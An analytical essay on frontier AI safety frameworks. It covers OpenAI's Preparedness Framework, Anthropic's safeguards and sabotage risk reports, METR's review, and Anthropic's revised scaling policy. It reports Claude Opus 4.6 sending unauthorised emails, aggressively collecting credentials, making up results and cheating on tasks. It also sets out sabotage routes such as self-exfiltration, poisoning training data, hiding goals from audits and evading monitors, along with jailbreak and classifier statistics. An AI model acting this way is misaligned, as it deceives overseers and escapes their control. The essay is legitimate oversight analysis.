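Thezvi objected most to the idea of a "Safeguards case" for a model that undermines its safeguards. He argued that if a highly capable model does that, the company has found a misaligned model and should not be considering a release. He accepted outside controls as an extra layer of defence but not as the main plan. An advantage of the claims about oversight and architecture is that they do not depend on the model being well-meaning, and OpenAI proposes to test the monitors against an agent trained to be hostile. However, the claims hold only if the model is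 no better at evading controls than the red team's agent, which becomes harder to show as models improve.

### Who decides

Once SAG has the Safeguards Report, it recommends deployment if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. If it is unsure, it can ask for further tests of the safeguards. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of deployment. OpenAI says SAG will try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

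SAG's recommendations go to the chief executive or his delegate, who can reject them. If SAG recommends giving a High biology model only to verified laboratories, for example, he can accept the residual risk himself and release the model to everyone. He can also decide without consulting SAG, because OpenAI kept the rule that the group cannot "filibuster". He appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The beta required him to consult the board about these appointments, but version 2 does not mention this requirement.

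The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A release does not have to wait for the board, whereas at Anthropic the board at least had to receive the decision and the report first.

OpenAI's staff can act as a modest check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, so they could find out that the chief executive had overruled the group, and they can report a suspected breach of the framework. In the framework, OpenAI promises the public only information about the results, the safeguards and its reasons for deployment, which it may redact or summarise. It does not promise to publish SAG's recommendation or, contrary to what The Decoder wrote, both reports with each new model. OpenAI arranges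 outside testing if it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the sharpest criticism of this arrangement in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted the framework's clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow or refuse an action, and concluded that it demands no evaluation of any risk. They argue partly that the framework is only a PDF file, but that is equally true of every voluntary policy. Their point about the chief executive is stronger because it rests on particular clauses. They also doubt that the board is a strong safeguard, because the board publicly tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

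Coggins and colleagues also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities, because version 2 drops that level and requires no extra safeguards below High. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. The change gave OpenAI little new freedom, since it could already release "medium" models under the beta version and had done so with o1, but it did remove a public warning that a model's capabilities were rising.

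SAG also recommends changes to the framework itself, and the chief executive decides whether to make them. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy.

### If a rival releases a model without comparable safeguards

OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It argues that such a release could significantly raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

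The last condition would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. If they stop 99 of 100 disguised requests and a rival's stop 50, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 and still be more protective. It would also have to meet the condition about overall risk, which it assesses itself. If the two models are equally capable, OpenAI could argue that attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model. If its own model is much better, the 40 requests that now get through could give attackers help that the rival's model cannot.

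Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the clause showed that competition, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions. Thezvi was more sympathetic. He liked the duty to acknowledge the change, because OpenAI would have to draw attention to another company's recklessness. He wanted OpenAI to name the company, and a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's safeguards were stricter, so that two companies could not each claim the other was the reckless one. He worried most that OpenAI might use a rival that was well behind as an excuse for the change.

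OpenAI can also use the same argument without meeting these conditions. Whenever SAG judges a set of safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and how well protected they are. A weakly protected rival model can therefore help OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing anything.

### The rule for Critical capability

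OpenAI reserved Critical for abilities that could create new ways to cause severe harm. Its definitions for weapons and cyberattacks stayed close to the beta's, although letting anyone create a known biological or chemical threat no longer makes a model Critical. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

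The rule is stricter than anything OpenAI wrote about High, where development may continue under tighter security. But the halt ends once safeguards are "specified", and a company can specify a safeguard long before it works. Another passage closes most of this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Version 2 does not describe those safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

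Thezvi knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be enough at the Critical level, and argued that a halt has to come before a model reaches it. OpenAI partly agrees, because it also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will become Critical.

For self-improvement, though, one of the two definitions of Critical can be confirmed only in hindsight. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it has produced generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would then take four weeks. If OpenAI needed three months at that pace to confirm that a model met this definition, it would be three generations further on by then. Thezvi put the number at four or more, because each new model would help to build the next. OpenAI calls this definition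 a lagging indicator, so it presumably expects to notice the superhuman researcher first.

OpenAI had not released the promised update when the first serious candidate for the Critical threshold appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet that threshold for cybersecurity. The company was still preparing the next version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

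## The documents published in 2025 and early 2026

Anthropic used its ASL-3 protections for the first time in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It published a general report on the protections and a redacted copy of the Safeguards Report that its policy required. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. In October 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic published its first two sabotage risk reports, on whether its models might work against it. It wrote the February report to the standard of the affirmative case on misalignment, for a model it could barely place below the AI R&D-4 threshold.

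### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic no longer ruled out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, mainly because the model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests that stand in for parts of weapons work, and because some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections and kept open the option of returning the model to ASL-2. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

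After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to prepare the protections for its next leading model whether or not that model would need them, so it did not have to choose between delaying the launch and rushing the evaluation.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the protections were good enough. Anthropic removed proprietary information, details that could help attackers and unfinished analyses from the public copy. The removals matter most for threat modelling, where the public copy has only a two-page summary and a note that the details are internal, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic made the compelling case that its policy required. For models running on partners' systems, the public copy notes only that documentation exists.

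### How Anthropic read its own standard

The policy required protections that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in their way. It argued that a numerical target would be unfounded because nobody has real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk.

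Anthropic acknowledged that other readings were possible and rejected two strict ones, which would have required it to guard against every conceivable path or stop every attack. Its own reading was much less strict than either. One criterion in the policy called for evidence that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently, but a safeguard can be a significant obstacle and still leave a patient attacker with a fair chance of success.

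Anthropic narrowed the task further by assuming in its threat model that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. Such jailbreaks were easy to find and use before the new protections, and Anthropic aimed to change that.

Anthropic's main analysis left out an attacker who might get a good plan from the model in a short session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely this was, but thought that a person with months to spend would gain more from continuing advice.

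### The evidence for the safeguards

Anthropic's main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. It backed these up with slower monitors, a vetting process for users who needed exemptions, and contractors who searched forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needs 50 hours to find one.

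| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge with eight questions on chemical weapons | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers once, four answered all eight questions, after 50 hours on average | Earlier classifiers |
| Attacks by 405 invited red-teamers over more than 3,000 hours | Nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave about as much detail as an unprotected model | Earlier classifiers |
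| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 biology questions | The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples | No new kinds of attack |
| Two public sets of questions on hazardous science | The new classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% | The sets leave out the most dangerous questions |
| Retraining the classifiers on reported jailbreaks | The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53% | The classifiers blocked more harmless biology questions |
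| Trial with 24 novices planning how to obtain a virus | Novices with a jailbreak did no better than those with only a search engine | Eight people per group and one jailbreak |

The most impressive figures come from attacks on a different system from the classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4. The public challenge concerned chemical weapons, whereas the Opus 4 classifiers initially covered only biological ones. They were also smaller than the ones in the challenge, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, which it warned might make them less robust. The new classifiers did stop 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the invited red-teamers. But this is weak evidence of how well they would stop new attacks.

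The novice trial has a different weakness, which is that each of its three groups had only eight people. One group had only internet search, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model with a jailbreak written by an expert. The third group did about as well as the first, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both, which suggests that the jailbreak had made the protected model's answers much worse. With such small groups, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautioned against applying the result to all jailbreaks.

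Anthropic concluded from this that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available at most one day in every five to ten. The novice in the earlier example needed 42 days of help and had a year to get it. He would succeed after 210 days if a jailbreak worked one day in five, but would run out of time if it worked one day in ten, because he would then need 420 days. Anthropic's estimate therefore includes both outcomes, and the conclusion depends on how much worse the answers become when he uses a jailbreak.

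It also depends on the assumption that he has to spread his questions out. If he can prepare 40 questions in advance and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak works, the other nine days hardly matter. Anthropic would reply that he does not know what to ask until he has tried something and failed, which is plausible for laboratory work but hard to verify.

Anthropic considered six other ways for an attacker to get sustained help, such as buying a secret jailbreak, stealing the weights or abusing a trusted user's exemption. It judged each unlikely, mostly by reasoning about the steps involved. It admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help or chose other kinds of weapons.

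Anthropic also had to specify in advance what evidence it would monitor. Its list included new public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of active bounty hunters, but set no cutoffs. If something changed enough to weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and act. Anthropic described the possible responses as examples, not commitments.

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. It limited how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights, because the weights are large files and slow copying gives staff time to notice a theft. Employees needed a second person's approval for access. Anthropic had 5.2% of its staff working on security and related areas, near the bottom of the range that its policy expected and a smaller share than a year earlier.

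The Safeguards Report sets out the threats, the protections, the evidence and the assumptions behind its conclusion, and Anthropic promises in it to review the whole argument at least once a year. Anthropic does not call the document a safety case. The report does not name the people who approved it, although the policy gave that decision to the chief executive and the RSO.

### The pilot report on sabotage

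The Safeguards Report was about people who want to misuse a model. Anthropic (2025) examined the model's own conduct in a pilot sabotage risk report on Opus 4, completed on 26 October 2025. The report defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research might falsify results, leading the company to trust a safeguard that does not work.

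The policy did not require this report, because Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below AI R&D-4. Anthropic wrote it to practise the kind of argument it expected to need for later models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It did not give a probability, because it did not think anyone understood the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one.

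Most of the reassurance came from the limits of Opus 4's abilities. The model was unreliable at tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. When testers told it to carry out a second task in secret, it usually gave itself away. Anthropic also found no sign that the model had dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, though it might still misbehave in rare situations.

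An argument based on a model's weaknesses becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic found that the reasoning in its pilot report also covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the later stages of the review, both had shown warning signs of recognising when they were being tested. The report's conclusion no longer applied to all of Anthropic's models by the time the report was completed.

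Anthropic asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team to review the pilot, and included their reviews with the report. Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic revised the text in response, but only to describe the existing situation more clearly, and added no safeguards. It presented the reviews as a trial of a "potential future accountability process".

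### The promise made with Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. In a post quoted by NDTV (2026), it said it made this commitment because it knew future models would be close to the threshold.

This promise meant that Anthropic no longer had to determine whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4 before doing the work that crossing it would require. It had handled the weapons threshold the same way for Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at first described the promise as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. According to the card's change log, Anthropic restored the missing word "frontier" on 10 February. With that word included, a small, cheap model that overtakes Opus 4.5 a year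 later may not need a report.

Anthropic kept the promise the same day by publishing its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. The model was already on sale and widely used inside the company. Anthropic could publish the report after the launch because it had judged that Opus 4.6 was still below the AI R&D-4 threshold.

Anthropic admitted that this judgement was shaky. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model was below the threshold. In one test, models rewrite code to make it run faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with a new scaffold.

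Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None believed that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it still struggled to manage a week's work alone and to change course when new information came in. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, a spread that shows how subjective such a survey is.

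The result was also less unanimous than it looked, because five of the 16 had initially given answers that pointed towards the threshold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three had first called such a replacement likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR noted that the follow-up could have put pressure on them.

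### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It believed this was true of the risk its models added to the risk from other companies, and would also be true of the whole industry's risk if every developer had similar models and precautions.

The argument distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A model with coherent misaligned goals pursues the same dangerous aim in many situations and hides it. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves dangerously only in certain circumstances, such as after reading an unusual prompt, and does not plan ahead for those circumstances. Anthropic made four general claims, mostly about the coherent kind. METR assessed each claim twice, first in the version of the report it received in February and again after Anthropic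 revised the report in March.

| Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | METR in February | METR in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals | Earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use | Mostly agreed | Agreed |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated situations, real use, outside tests and study of the model's inner workings | Agreed | Agreed |
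| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | The model makes mistakes, and similar audits exposed deliberately misaligned models | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 would find it very difficult to do ambitious harm despite the safeguards | It is weak at long plans and at reasoning that it does not write out | Agreed | Agreed |

To support the claim about training, Anthropic relied heavily on Opus 4.6's similarity to Opus 4.5. It also used Opus 4.5 to inspect the new model's training tasks and score how much each might reward seeking power. No task scored above 18 out of 100. Anthropic told METR privately that the inspection had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that arguing from a safe predecessor works only while each model resembles the last.

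The alignment assessment found that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, collected login credentials too aggressively or made up results when a tool failed. In some tests where it operated a computer, it knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with that finding, although Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage does not cover harm in which a person's bad intentions play a central part.

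Anthropic attributed most of the misbehaviour to excessive eagerness to finish the task. A model protecting a secret goal would have little reason to draw attention to itself by sending stray emails. This is good reason to doubt that these incidents had a hidden purpose, but it does not rule out a separate goal that the tests failed to reveal.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such a goal. Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments was that a model might recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem it had foreseen in 2023. It argued that Opus 4.6 made too many ordinary mistakes, such as miscalculating dates and accidentally deleting files, to keep up a deception across thousands of interactions.

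Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models that it had made misaligned on purpose. An automated auditor found the problem in seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was deliberately doing poor research, which is also among Anthropic's routes to catastrophe. In another exercise, the auditor rated all four models from a flawed training process as worse than their normal counterparts. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteur models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. These results are encouraging, but all the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had tried hard to make the misalignment difficult to find in only one exercise.

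The last claim depends on how well the model can think without writing its reasoning down. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person two to three minutes. Anthropic inferred that the model would have to write out a complex plan for sabotage, where staff or automated monitors could read it. Anthropic reviewed code and monitored much, but not all, of the model's internal use, and it had not tested the monitors from end to end.

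### Eight routes to catastrophe

Anthropic then applied these claims to eight "pathways" by which sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe. For each one, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest steps would be.

Frequency matters because repeated attempts are hard to hide. Suppose the company notices one act of sabotage in ten. If the model needs 50 acts to succeed, its chance of going unnoticed every time is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If one act is enough, the chance is 90%, and the company has to rely on that act being difficult or on the model having no tendency to attempt it.

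The calculation fails when the sabotage looks like ordinary poor work. If a model slows down safety research by writing slightly worse code, for example, there may be nothing for anyone to notice. For sabotage of this kind, Anthropic relied mainly on its finding that Opus 4.6 had no inclination to attempt it.

| Pathway | Frequency and difficulty | Weight on the model's lack of inclination | METR's view that the risk is low |
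|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work throughout safety research | High, low | Strong | Mostly agreed |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Low, high | Moderate | Agreed |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models | Low, high | Moderate | Agreed |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Mostly agreed |
| Copying itself out of the company | Low, high | Moderate | Agreed |
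| Running unsupervised inside the company | Moderate, high | Moderate | Agreed |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Agreed |
| Influencing decisions in major governments | High, moderate | Strong | Mostly agreed |

METR had reservations about exactly the three pathways where Anthropic relied most on the model's lack of inclination. The evidence for this lack of inclination came from the alignment assessment, which METR did not think was sensitive enough to be relied on so heavily.

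Anthropic argued that these pathways, and others that the same precautions would address, covered the vast majority of the risk, but it did not claim that its list was complete.

It also listed 13 assumptions behind its conclusion, with examples of what would undermine each. One was that many people could see what the model was doing. This would fail if Anthropic used a new model in a risky role where fewer than 25 technical staff had meaningful insight into its behaviour. Another was that progress was gradual, which a fivefold increase in one kind of training could call into question. Staff can use the list, like the note about train speed in the level crossing's safety case, to see when they can no longer rely on the old argument.

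Despite this structure, Anthropic called the document a risk report and not a safety case. The main text does not name anyone who approved the conclusion. Later that month, Anthropic reused the opening claims in the broader Risk Report it published under version 3.0 of its policy.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both of its reviews, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

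METR disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment. It expected models to recognise many of Anthropic's simulated situations as artificial, and wanted a closer study of how often this happened and how it changed their behaviour. It also pointed to misconduct that the assessment had missed. While measuring how well the models handled long tasks, METR found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

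Anthropic saw this kind of behaviour as consistent with a model that is too eager to complete its tasks. METR accepted that the behaviour was much less severe than a coherent hidden goal, but reasoned that an assessment that had missed these problems could also have missed worse ones. METR's inference seems safer for judging the assessment, because an innocent explanation for the cheating does not make the assessment better at finding problems.

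METR also objected that Anthropic had not convincingly shown the limits of the model's abilities. It doubted that a survey of 16 employees would reliably catch dangerous new skills, and thought it was still possible to design tests that could set an upper limit on those abilities. It wanted Anthropic to state which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail, so that others could check. METR's own early results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring without writing out its reasoning. METR nevertheless agreed that it would be very difficult for Opus 4.6 to do ambitious harm.

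METR also noticed that the Opus 4.6 report omitted an assumption Anthropic had listed in the pilot, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale in a way that gave the model greater opportunities for sabotage. METR thought the case about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if this assumption were false.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR removed two significant and six minor objections as a result. One of them was that Anthropic's claim about training concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that misalignment could also arise at other stages. In the second edition of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the revised claim but remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals.

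### When the review took place and who controlled it

The outside review came too late to affect the release. METR officially began on 11 February, the day after Anthropic published the report, and sent its first draft two weeks later. METR (2026) published its February and March reviews together on 12 March. It recommended the February review to readers because that review assessed the report as METR first received it, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

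The delay also gave METR evidence that did not exist before the launch. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement in March therefore does not show that it would have agreed before Anthropic decided to release the model.

METR had much better access than the public. It read all five passages that Anthropic had removed, saw a draft of the internal team's review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that publishing the removed passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk. Anthropic also told METR privately about flaws in one of its covert sabotage tests, and said that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that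 other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

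## Anthropic in 2026: Risk Reports replace the earlier documents

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The rewritten policy no longer contains the general promise to hold back dangerous models until protections are adequate. It makes recommendations for the whole AI industry, sets out more modest plans for Anthropic itself, and introduces two new kinds of document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Report.

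Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

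### Recommendations for the industry and plans for the company

Version 3.0 has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic describes what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
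| Novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help towards weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
| High-stakes sabotage: models with enough trust, access and skill to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
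| Automated research and development (R&D): two years of AI progress in one | Research on security, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic uses "will" in its own plans and "should" in the recommendations. It expects to meet the recommendations for non-novel weapons and sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For automated R&D, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

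The difference is clearest in the treatment of insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It now recommends that developers who reach the automated R&D threshold protect themselves against every employee, including the chief executive. In a post on the details of the new version, thezvi welcomed this and took it to mean that Anthropic's own security must now cover insiders. The text supports only part of that reading, because Anthropic itself plans to log critical development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

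Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make these arguments and whether the arguments were good enough, but until then it has to judge its own.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. It may change them, but will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. In February it set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Anthropic made the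 comparison itself, but the example suggests that a non-binding goal can still lead a company to do the work.

### What remained of the earlier documents

The phrase "affirmative case" appears once in version 3.0, in the changelog entry about version 2.0. Safety cases, Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports are also mentioned only in that entry. Anthropic now writes "strong argument" instead, in all four recommendations and twice in an appendix on competitors, but does not define the phrase. Anthropic says it prefers to describe the sort of argument a developer should make because lists of required controls had proved too rigid for future models.

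| Requirement in version 2.2 | What happened to it | What version 3.0 contains |
|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment without adequate protections | Vanished as a general rule | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Capability Report with an affirmative case that the model is below a threshold | Vanished | A Risk Report gives the evidence and Anthropic's view on whether a model has crossed |
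| Safeguards Report showing that protections meet a standard | Vanished | A Risk Report describes the protections and their effectiveness |
| Affirmative case on misaligned goals | Survived as a recommendation | A strong argument against sabotage |
| ASL-4 security for the higher AI R&D threshold | Survived as a recommendation | Security near RAND's fourth level |
| ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Still a commitment | Equal or stronger protections over time |
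| Full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of other improvements | Vanished | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Notice to the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 | Vanished | Nothing comparable |
| Outside check of compliance with procedures, about once a year | Still a commitment | The same |

Because version 3.0 dropped the Capability Report, inconclusive evidence no longer counts against the model as it did under version 2.2. Anthropic must instead publish what it believes and why. Readers may find the reasoning weak, but a weak argument does not by itself trigger stronger protections.

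Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. The recommended argument about sabotage now depends on how much a company relies on its models and what those models can access. These factors are a better measure of the risk, since a mediocre model with broad access could do more harm than a brilliant one without it.

The recommendation is also more specific than the old requirement for an affirmative case. Anthropic writes that the argument can be simple at first and rest on the model's weaknesses, but will probably later need some mix of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no inclination to deceive. At the automated R&D threshold, developers should also consider that much of their evidence may be suspect, because AI systems could have produced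 or manipulated it.

### What goes into a Risk Report

A Capability Report covered one model at one point in time, while a Risk Report covers every publicly available model. It also covers models in internal use that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than its public ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report before releasing a model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis, for example in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. For an internal model, it must publish this discussion within 30 days of determining that the model is risky enough to require one.

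For each type of threat, a Risk Report has to cover:

- how the harm could come about
- the evidence on the models' abilities and behaviour
- the protections and how well they work
- the remaining risk, and whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold and met its own recommendation.

The report must also assess the overall risk, lay out plans for monitoring it, and review any missed Roadmap goals and any decisions to use risky models internally between reports.

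Anthropic can change a practice described in a Risk Report if it reports the change, generally in the next Risk Report, which may be almost six months away. For example, it could write that two employees must approve any access to the weights, and later decide that one is enough. Anthropic also says it "should" make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

Anthropic must now also explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Under version 2.2, it had to judge only whether the risk was acceptable. Anthropic could now conclude that a model poses a substantial risk and still go ahead because the model speeds up medical research. People judge most technologies this way, but Anthropic does not explain how to weigh a faster cure against a small chance of a global catastrophe, and the people who bear the risk have no part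 in the judgement.

If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and relies partly on marginal risk analysis to justify continuing, it must compare its models and protections with those of its rivals. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of staying at the frontier, and list what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. This is stricter than Google DeepMind's framework, which allows a safety case to take rival models into account without such an acknowledgment.

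### Who prepares, approves and receives a report

The same two people decide as before, but the board and the trust now learn of most decisions later, and the public sees much more of the reasoning.

| Step | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff write two reports about a model | Internal specialists write one report on all covered models |
| Approval | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO, plus the board and the LTBT if marginal risk analysis plays a major role |
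| Board and trust informed | Before the company proceeds | Promptly after approval |
| Employees | Summaries for most, a nearly complete version for some | The full report for at least 200, a minimally redacted one for all with regular clearance |
| Public | Summaries | The report with redactions |
| Outside review | Advice, with no duty to publish it | Published commentary in some circumstances |

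Giving the board and the trust a vote on marginal risk analysis is an improvement, because they could not block a release under version 2.2. However, Anthropic does not define a "major role" or say who decides whether the analysis played one. Management can approve the report without the board or the trust if it judges that the analysis played a minor role.

Anthropic may redact a public report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Under version 3.0, it must get an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the automated R&D threshold, and the redactions are so heavy that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare that the redactions are that heavy. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached the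 threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that a model has not, it does not have to get an outside review under this rule.

Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report almost unredacted within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, the redactions and any disagreements, and can publish anything except confidential information. Normally, the chief executive and the RSO have already approved the report before the reviewers receive it, so the review can influence only later decisions.

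### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Version 3.2, issued on 29 April, expanded outsiders' role the most. It let the trust request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not a model was highly capable, so a review no longer depended solely on management's view of the model. The trust also gained the power to approve the reviewers and the right to regular briefings.

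In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for novel weapons. Previously, a model reached it by providing significant help. Now a well-resourced team must be able to use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from design to deployment. However, the weapon's consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, rather than far worse. Because these changes have opposite effects, it is hard to tell whether a given model is now more or less likely to reach the threshold.

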